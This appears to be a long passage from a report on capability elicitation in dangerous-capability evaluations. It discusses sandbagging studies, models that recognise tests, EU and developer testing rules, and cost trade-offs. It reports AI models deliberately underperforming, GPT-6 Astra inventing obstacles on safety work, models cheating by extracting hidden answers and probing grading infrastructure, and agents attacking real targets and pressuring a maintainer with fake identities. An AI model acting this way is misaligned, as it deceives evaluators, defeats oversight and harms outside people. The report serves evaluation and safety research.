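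A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, which are simple classifiers for detecting signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three benign models as sandbaggers, often because the odd habits looked suspicious. In a second phase, with 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

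Training was much better at removing the underperformance than at identifying it. Taylor and colleagues found that training on one correct demonstration from the test restored both sandbaggers to full performance. This training sometimes improved the benign models too, so a jump in the score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

In a capability evaluation, if one demonstration raises a model's score from 30% to 60%, the evaluator should use 60%, whether the model was hiding its ability or had misunderstood the question format. Which explanation is correct matters much more when deciding whether to trust the model with other work.

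The demonstrations have to come from the tasks on which the model is sandbagging. Training models on tasks where they weren't sandbagging failed to restore their performance on tasks where they were, and Greenblatt and colleagues had little success when they trained on a subject outside the locked ones. An evaluator therefore can't count on harmless practice problems to reveal a hidden dangerous ability. But good demonstrations of dangerous tasks are hazardous to produce and may require rare expertise. If the model is better than any available expert, nobody may be able to write them.

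According to both studies, a password lock is a crude stand-in for real sandbagging. A model that underperforms for reasons of its own might resist training in ways that the models in these studies didn't. The auditing game used only two sandbaggers in its main round, both based on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and only tests with clear right answers.

### Underperformance in models nobody locked

Ordinary models sometimes underperform on purpose too. In March 2026, OpenAI published research with Apollo Research on how its o3 model reasoned about grading and oversight. In one scenario, the model answers capability questions after learning that a high score will have an unwelcome consequence, such as blocking its deployment. A version of o3 from late in its capability training deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of samples, and the released version did so in 10.8%.

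A more recent and more puzzling case comes from OpenAI findings quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Researchers noticed that Astra was abandoning working solutions on safety research and reporting obstacles that didn't exist, so they built a coding test with matched tasks. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the prompt presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities research. Adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such gap.

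OpenAI has no evidence that this was strategic. Marcus Williams, a researcher there, suggests that Astra may be treating the safety tasks as suspicious but stopping short of openly refusing them. That is less alarming than a plan to sabotage safety work, but it's a problem for dangerous-capability evaluations, whose tasks often look far more suspicious than safety research. Using a helpful-only model removes open refusals but may not remove low-effort work. An easy check is to present matched tasks with alarming and neutral purposes and compare the scores.

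### What written reasoning reveals

A chain of thought can provide strong evidence of under-elicitation. If a model writes that it should miss a few questions to stay below a threshold, its score doesn't reflect the best it can do. Neither does the score of a model that misreads the task or wrongly decides that a tool is off limits. These problems are hard to find from the final answer alone, which is a good reason to turn reasoning on during tests and read it.

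A chain of thought with no sign of deliberate underperformance is much weaker evidence. In most sessions where Astra underperformed, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to do so, and OpenAI's monitors flagged nothing. The red team in the auditing game trained underperformance directly into its models, so the models could underperform without reasoning about it.

OpenAI's o3 study produced a result that is hard to interpret. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, the share of samples in which o3 reasoned about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% late in capability training to 2.7% in the released version. Misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight.

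### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) addresses this problem. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the company finds each generation better at recognising tests. Stronger models notice synthetic data, inconsistent tool results and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular response. A test that looked realistic to one model may therefore look artificial to its successor, and the results may overstate or understate how often the model would misbehave in real use.

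Safety tests can make models look worse than they are in real use, the opposite of the error people fear. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how well six OpenAI models respected warnings they came across while working, both in a safety test and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae.

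The models mentioned being tested far more often in the test than in the real cases, but this doesn't seem to have caused the gap. When Hsu and Arnesen told an agent only that it was in an evaluation, its performance didn't change significantly. Telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one moved performance substantially in opposite directions. Infobae reports a success rate of 61.3% when a model had worked out the objective and 22.8% when it thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions. Models that thought this presumably took the warning for a planted trick and ignored it. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models is a small sample.

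This was a test of behaviour rather than ability, and it's unclear how far the result applies to capability tests. During the part of o3's training that OpenAI studied, the model's remarks about being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests and stayed at zero on capability tests. More general reasoning about graders and oversight increased on both. A model that mistakes a capability test for a test of its restraint could easily hold back, so the prompt should state plainly that the evaluator wants its best performance.

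Anthropic's models also recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a choice. The figure for three earlier models was 32–36%. The measure relies on interpretability tools, which examine the model's internal activity, so it can include cases where the model wrote nothing about being tested. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how these choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done, which readers need to know to adjust the results.

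One proposed remedy is to make tests closer to ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes an OpenAI method in which the new model continues real conversations that have had identifying details removed. This suits tests of everyday behaviour but is less useful for dangerous capabilities, since few ordinary conversations contain a serious attempt at the tasks that worry evaluators.

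### Memorised answers and lucky guesses

Badly run tests can also produce scores that are too high. A model may have seen the answer during training, guessed it, or found a way to pass without doing the task.

METR recommends that evaluators throw out a success as memorised only if they have specific evidence, such as the model quoting a published solution at length or scoring highly despite reasoning poorly throughout. A surprisingly good result isn't enough by itself, because it may come from the new ability that the evaluation is meant to find. If the evidence holds up, the evaluator drops the task and recalculates the total.

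Lucky guesses tend to produce erratic scores. METR gives the example of an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on six attempts at one task. Ambiguous instructions or a task that sometimes crashes may also cause this pattern, so evaluators still need to read the transcripts. Occasional successes on tasks far beyond the model's usual level are another warning sign.

METR deliberately makes it harder to remove a suspicious success than to fix a spurious failure. An evaluator can alter and rerun a task the model passed only if the code has a clear bug or new human attempts show that the task has become easier. The resulting scores will probably err on the high side, which is safer for a test of dangerous abilities.

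### Cheating

CAISI distinguishes two kinds of cheating in its agent tests. In solution contamination, the model finds the answer, for instance online. In grader gaming, it exploits the scoring program without doing the task properly. CAISI used a language model to search its logs for both and had people check each successful case it reported.

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, examined cyber tests in which a model must find a hidden string of characters. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time without being prompted to. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task and probed the testing software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models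 didn't cheat consistently more or less often than weaker ones.

In one case, the institute accidentally made a task impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing infrastructure, which set off a security alert. From the score alone, this would have looked like an ordinary failure, but the transcript shows that the task was broken and that the model could make a fairly sophisticated attempt at something it shouldn't have done.

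Asking the models afterwards didn't reliably uncover cheating, because they didn't consistently admit to it. They described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading their reasoning was little better, because they often cheated without writing anything about it. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to reason before each action, rarely wrote any reasoning for the actions that the monitor flagged. Other models considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

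UK AISI therefore combines an automated monitor with manual review of transcripts. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. The monitor can miss cases, so the institute treats the cheating rates it measures as lower bounds.

Test awareness makes cheating harder to measure. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that added a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one artificial environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up, a low cheating rate in an obvious test is weak evidence that a model works honestly elsewhere.

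### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating had its largest known effect on a published capability estimate in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had run in the same ReAct scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests.

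METR calculated Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure is METR's standard method, but it can underestimate Sol, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut hadn't existed. Counting cheating as success clearly overestimates the model. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

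METR still concluded that Sol didn't reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models. That judgment seems reasonable, but the test designed to measure Sol's ability contributed little to it.

To get a better estimate, an evaluator would have to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks, as they would after fixing a broken tool. METR thinks the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so clearer rules might help. In a cyber evaluation, the original attempts would still be worth keeping, because a model that breaks into the grading software has demonstrated a hacking skill, even though it hasn't solved the assigned task. The evaluator should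 report that skill separately from the score.

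## What developers, institutes and rules now require

The European Union's rules come closest to making reasoning elicitation a legal duty, but they don't specify how much is required. Government institutes give more specific but voluntary advice. Developers publish their own testing policies and can be penalised under a California law for breaking them.

### Binding and voluntary rules in the EU

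The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. In July 2025, the European Commission released a *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) to help companies comply. Its Safety and Security chapter lists four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

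Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company can show in other ways that it meets the Act's requirements, and following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. The duties took effect for new models in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models or order recalls were due to start in August 2026. For models already on the market, Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, gives a date of August 2027.

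### The elicitation standard in Appendix 3.2

Appendix 3.2 of the Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art and that minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model, such as sandbagging. Its examples are fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and adapting test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding and tools. These cover effort settings and token budgets, though the Appendix doesn't mention chain-of-thought reasoning by name.

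One of the Appendix's two minimum standards is that a developer's elicitation must match what the relevant misusers could do. The developer identifies these misusers by writing scenarios for each risk, so it has a lot of influence over how much elicitation it must do. UK AISI points out that malicious actors differ in their elicitation skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power.

Matching even a weak attacker can require fairly extensive testing. Suppose a hobbyist has $500 to spend on a cyberattack. UK AISI paid about $10 for an average cyber attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens, so the hobbyist could afford 50 attempts at that price. A developer that gave its model one attempt at each task, with a limit of a million tokens, would fall well short of matching the hobbyist.

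The other minimum is that tests must match how people are expected to use the model, for instance by giving it an equivalent scaffold or the same tools. The developer has to consider the products it plans to build the model into, and any products it knows of that use similar models, unless it can rule out the same use of its own model. If a developer sells an agent that keeps the model's hidden reasoning between calls, testing the model only in software that discards that reasoning would seem to breach this standard. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores suggests how much the choice of software could matter.

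The Appendix doesn't set an effort level, token budget or number of attempts, and it doesn't require developers to test at several budgets or compare runs with and without reasoning. The methods it lists are only examples, so a developer could presumably leave one out if its elicitation were still state of the art.

This wording has the advantage of raising the standard as practice improves. A budget of 2.5 million tokens per cyber task may have been defensible before UK AISI published its results with 50 million, but it is much harder to defend now. But a developer and the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules, could easily disagree about what counts as state of the art for a particular test.

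Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires evaluation teams to have enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and reruns, and enough engineering support to fix bugs and refusals that could lower scores. Where appropriate, they must also have access to the model's chains of thought and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum evaluation time for most risks and methods.

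Developers must also give outside evaluators adequate access, time and resources. They must involve such evaluators unless they can't find qualified ones or the model is similar to one they have already judged safe. Some outside testers told Axios they now get only a few days with a model, far less than twenty business days.

### Reporting, safety margins and exemptions

Before releasing a model, a developer that has signed the Code of Practice sends the AI Office a Model Report. It must describe how the developer ran and scored each relevant evaluation, how it elicited the model, and how the scores compare across model versions and test settings. So a developer that tested a model at two effort levels would presumably have to report both scores. The report also compares the risk from the fully elicited model with the risk once safeguards are in place.

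The developer has to include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These are useful, but five samples can miss a problem that affects a minority of runs. If a badly chosen token limit cut off 10% of an agent's runs, five random samples would include at least one of those runs only 41% of the time. If it cut off half the runs, they would include one 97% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, so it could follow up on anything suspicious.

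The Code also requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, to account for possible under-elicitation and for improvements after the test. The margin must be "appropriate", but the Code doesn't specify a size.

UK AISI's results give a rough idea of how large the margin might need to be. The institute and Irregular found that models solved about 8% of the institute's cyber tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. If a developer stopped at 10 million tokens and its model scored 54% against a capability threshold of 60%, a similar gain from the larger budget would put the model at 62%. A five-point margin would therefore be too small, because it would raise the score only to 59%.

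The "lighter-touch" tests that companies run during development are exempt from the elicitation standard in Appendix 3. Companies use the results to help decide whether to assess a model more thoroughly, so a quick test with reasoning turned off could miss a dangerous ability. The Code requires a full assessment before release, which would limit the damage, but the damage could be more serious if staff use the model internally for months first.

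A developer can also skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. If the new model has a lower default effort level, as Claude Opus 5.5 does compared with Opus 5, a developer that tested both at their defaults might miss an improvement. The Code applies its elicitation standard to these benchmarks, so such a comparison shouldn't qualify.

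### Advice from government institutes

UK AISI's elicitation protocol is a checklist for the institute's own researchers. Its Science of Evaluations team standardised how different teams run elicitation experiments so that results would be easier to compare and reproduce. Researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, then run a pilot study. They guard against test data leaking into tuning, and they report techniques that failed as well as those that worked, so that colleagues don't repeat the experiments.

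According to UK AISI's summary, the craftsmanship part of the checklist covers finding and fixing egregious failures, making sure the model uses external tools properly, and trying every prompt technique that could improve its performance, including chain-of-thought reasoning. The institute treats some of the more intuitive advice as evolving norms and has a working group to develop it.

The checklist's "chain-of-thought reasoning" item mattered more for older models, since current reasoning models gain little from a step-by-step prompt. The summary's examples of elicitation techniques are prompts, tools, choosing the best of several answers, scaffolds, and groups of model instances that criticise each other. They don't include effort settings or token budgets, although UK AISI has published detailed research on budgets elsewhere. An evaluator who borrows the checklist should probably read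 the item as covering effort settings and token budgets too.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives more explicit advice on effort settings. This guide for outside evaluators who use existing tests comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. It recommends that evaluators choose a reasoning effort that suits the purpose of the evaluation and report it with the results. They should also record how many attempts the model got, how they combined the attempts into a score, which company hosted the model and whether its safeguards were on.

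The guide says that higher effort generally improves performance but costs more, and that the size of the improvement depends on the subject. That is a reasonable starting point, though both Sun et al. and Gema et al. found that the highest setting isn't reliably the best.

The International Network recommends that evaluators always score different models' answers in the same way, but lets them vary the prompts and settings if they want to find out what each model is capable of. A model's results with a poorly suited prompt are weak evidence of what it could do with a better one.

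Evaluators who tune a setup also need separate data for the final score. The guide suggests two to five items for initial exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. It cites UK AISI's protocol for this split and calls failing to keep the data separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

The network offers these proportions only as a rule of thumb, and they work badly for small sets of agent tasks. OpenAI's test of research bugs has 41 tasks, so only about 8 to 12 would be left for the final score. With ten tasks and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points. Tuning on the test tasks tends to make the score too high, but in a dangerous-capability evaluation that is usually less serious than missing an ability. An evaluator with so few tasks could reasonably report scores for both the held-out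 tasks and the full set, clearly labelled.

The guide does not cover agent tests, though the network thinks many of the guide's practices apply to them too. This is a significant gap because agent tests provide much of the evidence on cyber risk and are where budgets and scaffolds matter most. The network refers readers to other sources on agent tests, including an example protocol from METR and draft US guidance. It also sees an open question in whether versions of an evaluation that use less compute count as good practice.

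CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote the US draft, AI 800-2. It released the draft in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers automated benchmark tests of language models and AI agents, from choosing a benchmark to reporting the results. The International Network, which was still linking to the draft in July, notes that the draft calls elicitation "performance optimisation". Like the network's guide, the draft is voluntary.

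### Promises in developers' safety frameworks

California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they test for dangerous capabilities and respond to them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, explain that the law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law may therefore discourage precise promises. A company that promised to test every model at several effort levels could presumably be fined if it didn't, while one that promised only to use elicitation "as appropriate" would have much less to violate.

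Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk organisation, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. One criterion, close to the EU Code's first minimum standard, was whether the developer justified treating its elicitation as comprehensive enough to match the efforts of potential attackers. Another was whether the developer explained how it accounts for enhancements after training, such as fine-tuning and better scaffolds.

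| Developer | Elicitation matches attackers' efforts | Later enhancements taken into account |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 75% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 25% |
| Meta | 50% | 25% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% |
| Nvidia | 0% | 10% |
| xAI, Magic, Naver and Cohere | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI ranked first on elicitation because its framework knowledgeably outlined several strategies. Anthropic and Microsoft acknowledged that they need to match realistic attackers and listed some methods, but gave no quantitative details. They did better on later enhancements. Anthropic considers widely available enhancements when it assesses a model, and Microsoft promised to repeat its evaluations at least every six months to check for progress in fine-tuning and tools.

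These promises need to go together, because even excellent elicitation becomes outdated. The two criteria are among five on capability testing. OpenAI scored 0% and Anthropic 100% on another of the five, which covers how often a company commits to run tests. Under the paper's weights, OpenAI gets 36% for the whole group and Anthropic gets 64%.

The scores measure what companies promise in their documents, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge may not reflect what the companies do. They also acknowledge that they assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and that the scoring involves subjective judgment. A 15-point difference between two companies therefore isn't very informative. The difference between the companies that discussed attackers' elicitation and the five that scored zero is more informative.

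Some of the scores may also be out of date, because companies keep revising their frameworks. Anthropic published version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and Google's current Frontier Safety Framework is also from 2026. In that framework, Google acknowledges that other actors may put much more effort into elicitation than it does, which is hard to reconcile with the EU standard of matching the efforts of misuse actors. A company in this position would need a larger safety margin to compensate.

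### What developers disclose about their tests

How a developer tested a particular model matters more than what it promised. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation with the requirements of Appendix 3.2. It found nothing about elicitation from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The table lists its findings for the other three by type of test. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and a dash means the institute listed nothing specific.

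| Model | Tests | Reasoning | Scaffold, tools and prompts | Token budget | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | CBRN | Extended thinking | Tools, agent software, prompts revised after failures | – | 5 on long virology questions |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Cyber | – | Code editor, terminal, resets, automatic summaries | Flexible | – |
| GPT-5 | CBRN | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 | Cyber | – | Tools | – | 12 |
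| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CBRN | – | Open-ended prompts over several turns | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cyber | Chain of thought and reflection loops | Scaffold, tools, prompt engineering | – | 10 to 50 |

The dashes don't prove that a developer's own document omitted the information, since the institute gave examples rather than a full inventory. The institute found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 described using helpful-only models, scaffolding and prompting where relevant, but didn't specify in which evaluations. Readers therefore couldn't tell from the card whether a low score in biology came from a well-elicited model.

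The Future of Life Institute recorded which methods developers mentioned, so a developer could get credit for a method it had barely used. OpenAI's 12 attempts per cyber task count as adapting inference compute, but they don't let the model reason for longer in any single attempt. Anthropic's "flexible" token limits could be generous or modest.

Google disclosed more useful detail about its tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro on machine-learning research. The model got 43 runs of 45 minutes each in one setup and 16 runs of two hours each in another. Each setup totaled about 32 hours, so comparing the scores could show whether the model made better use of many short runs or fewer long ones.

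Developers' disclosures don't match their promises very closely. OpenAI's framework got the highest elicitation score of the 12, but its system card was vague about which techniques it had used where. Meta's framework scored 50%, but the institute found no elicitation measures in its reporting on Llama 4. The lack of information about Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 is especially worrying because both are open-weight models, so their developers can't withdraw them if someone later finds a better way to elicit their capabilities.

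All three models in the table now have successors, and some of the newer reporting is more detailed. For GPT-6 Astra's search for browser flaws, OpenAI reported the reasoning setting, the maximum number of subagents and the hours until the first success. For its protein-function test, OpenAI published scores for both the helpful-only and ordinary versions.

McFadyen and colleagues checked published benchmark scores and found that token budgets are still often left out. Reporting the effort level, as the International Network recommends, wouldn't make up for this, because at the same effort level one agent can stop after 1 million tokens and another after 50 million.

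## The case for and against making reasoning runs standard

The EU Code calls for state-of-the-art elicitation but lets developers decide how much a model should reason in each test. A stricter policy would make reasoning runs standard. Developers would run every test on every new model at least once with a high effort level (or a chain-of-thought prompt, if the model wasn't trained to reason), a competent scaffold and a generous token budget.

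### The argument for inclusion

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A dangerous-capability battery should cover what plausible users could get the model to do.
2. Plausible users can get extra reasoning cheaply.
3. Extra reasoning raises the score on some of the tests.
4. A battery without reasoning runs can therefore miss a crossed threshold.

Most evaluators would agree that a test battery should cover plausible users, but they have to decide who those users are and how much they could spend. METR's example protocol for autonomy tests gives the agent a compute budget worth at least twice what a human would charge for the task. If an expert charges $100 an hour and needs 20 hours, the agent should get at least $4,000 for one attempt. By this standard, even UK AISI's 50-million-token cyber attempts, which cost about $10 each, have small budgets.

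METR concedes that a model that cost 20 times as much as a human could still be concerning. It settled on twice the human cost partly because agents at the time didn't make good use of much more compute, which is no longer true of cyber tasks. It also argues that a higher price mostly rules out threats in which agents have to compete economically with people. That argument makes sense for an agent that must earn money to pay for its own servers, but not for a terrorist group, which doesn't need to make a profit. For tasks where a single success would be enough, such as building a weapon, METR tentatively suggests ten times the usual budget, which the agent could spend on one long attempt or many short ones.

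The budget should therefore depend on the threat. An evaluator could set one limit for a hobbyist with $500 and another for a criminal group with $50,000. No evaluator can match a state's budget, so a low score supports claims only about weaker actors.

How much those actors must pay for the reasoning depends on what they need. They can raise a model's effort level by changing one setting, and long agent runs are also affordable. According to UK AISI, Irregular's runs of 1,000 turns cost under $1 on easier challenges, up to $20 on most hard ones and close to $100 on a few. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord points out that users with more money can now buy better answers, and that OpenAI was charging ten times as much for the version that used the most inference compute.

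However, these prices don't account for the provider's safeguards. A person who can pay for 50 million tokens on a closed model may still face refusals, filters and account suspension. The premise is strongest for open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, and for closed models at ordinary effort settings.

Experiments on effort levels and token budgets give good support to the premise that reasoning raises some scores. Ord suggests that two kinds of task are likely to benefit: those that people solve by methodical thinking, and those that take people a long time. Finding a flaw in a large program fits both descriptions, and recalling a fact about a virus fits neither. Since extra reasoning sometimes lowers a score, evaluators should add reasoning runs to the battery and keep the better result, without assuming that the longest run is best.

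If the premises hold, they support a modest conclusion. UK AISI gives an illustrative example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, an increase that could take it across a threshold. The increase would change a decision only if the threshold lay between those two rates. If a model is already over the threshold without reasoning, evaluators don't need a reasoning run to show that it is dangerous.

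A developer could accept all three premises and still leave out reasoning runs, setting a lower threshold to compensate. If reasoning always added 20 points, a threshold of 40% without it would work as well as 60% with it. But the gain varies from nothing to dozens of points depending on the model and task, and newer models tend to benefit more from large reasoning budgets. A threshold calibrated on last year's model could be badly wrong for this year's, and the developer would have to do reasoning runs to find out whether it was.

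### Cost and comparability

Five runs at each of 71 cyber puzzles would be a small addition to the cost of an evaluation like METR's. At the $10 average per run that UK AISI reported in March 2026, they would cost $3,550 per model (71 × 5 × $10), or $35,500 if every run cost $100, like Irregular's most expensive challenges. METR designed its protocol to cost less than $2 million and take less than a month, and calculated that a developer running ten such evaluations a year would spend $20 million.

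The actual cost may be higher. ARC Prize spent at least $17,300 on each run of GPT-6 Astra on a set of puzzle games, so an average from March may be too low for later models. Someone also has to read the transcripts, and an outside tester with only a few days may not have time for long runs even if it can afford them.

Costs also climb steeply because each further gain requires doubling the token budget. If a doubling adds three points, going from 50 million to 400 million tokens adds nine points and could cost eight times as much, or $28,400 in the example above. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Cost is a good reason not to make evaluators keep raising the budget until the score stops rising, but it is a weak objection to one well-funded reasoning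 run per model.

Evaluators also worry about losing comparability with older scores. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that UK AISI capped its time-horizon tests at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable across models. The institute added that success rates without the cap would be too high for it to calculate time horizons.

Evaluators can use a long run to approximate the result of the shorter runs given to earlier models. If an agent has 50 million tokens, they can count the tasks it solved within the first 2.5 million and compare that figure with the earlier models' scores. The comparison is imperfect because an agent that knows it has only 2.5 million tokens may work differently. If the scaffold or effort level changes, evaluators need another method, such as running both the old and new setups on two or three older models to measure how much the change adds.

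When success rates are too high to measure, the tasks have become too easy. The longest task in that set took a human only 12 hours. Holding the budget down keeps the tasks useful for tracking a trend, but it doesn't make the models less capable, so an evaluator making a safety decision needs harder tasks.

### Distance from the product, and false alarms

Another objection is that a reasoning run may test something the public can't use. For example, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports simulated cyberattacks by models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The target network had stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The two models in the title solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute cautions that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use.

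Testing Astra without its safeguards shows little about what an ordinary customer can do with it. But a developer deciding how strong the safeguards need to be can't assume that they work, so it first has to find out what the model could do without them. A second test of the product as sold can then show how much risk remains. Both results are useful, and confusion arises mainly when someone reports one as if it were the other.

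The risk of false alarms is a stronger objection. An evaluator could give a model hundreds of guesses, tell it after each one whether it was right, and have a team of specialists tune the scaffold for months. If the model crossed a threshold with help that no real actor would have, the result could delay a useful model or restrict its customers for little benefit. Repeated false alarms would also make people less willing to act on a real one.

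It helps to tie each run to a particular actor and use a budget, skill level and source of feedback that the actor could plausibly have. Evaluators should also count successes in a way that fits the threat. METR averages over repeated runs because checking whether a model succeeds at least once gives a very noisy result. Its tasks are mostly routine ones, and an autonomous agent would have to complete dozens of them in sequence. An agent that completes each of 24 such tasks 90% of the time would complete all of them 8% of the time, and one that completes each task 10% of the time would almost never complete them all. One success in ten attempts is therefore little cause for alarm about that threat, but it could matter a great deal if an attacker can retry until something works.

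The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the developer responds. METR treats its protocol as a conservative early warning. When a model crosses the threshold, METR thinks the developer should often pause and run better, more targeted tests before taking expensive precautions. A false alarm would then cause some weeks of delay. METR admits that a developer under commercial pressure could abuse this by designing the follow-up tests to get the result it wants. Independent experts should therefore scrutinise the new tests, and the developer should describe them in advance as far as it can.

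### When the test itself is dangerous

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block misuse, to match what a capable attacker could do. UK AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

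In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. The institute stopped the runs within about an hour of the first alert and found no resulting real-world harm, although it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

UK AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute had tightened internet access controls, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed its evaluation designs, and could now resume most evaluation activity. The pause covered September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so a safety failure in testing limited what the institute could test at an important time. The pause didn't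 stop all of AISI's work. An AISI post from 28 September reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

OpenAI describes a similar problem at Irregular, where a misconfiguration connected a test to the public internet and the fictional target's name happened to match a real domain. The model broke into the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. Irregular paused the evaluations. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* likewise concludes that the models mainly believed they were in simulated environments.

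The immediate problems in both incidents were internet access and poor containment, and neither incident shows that a chain of thought is dangerous in itself. A model that reasons before answering a multiple-choice question can't attack anyone if it has no tools. But large budgets on hard agent tasks probably add to the danger, because they give an agent more time to look for routes its operators didn't intend. UK AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. In some of its runs, a misconfigured prompt had led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended scope. Some agents with the right instructions also went beyond that scope, so the misconfiguration doesn't fully explain the behaviour.

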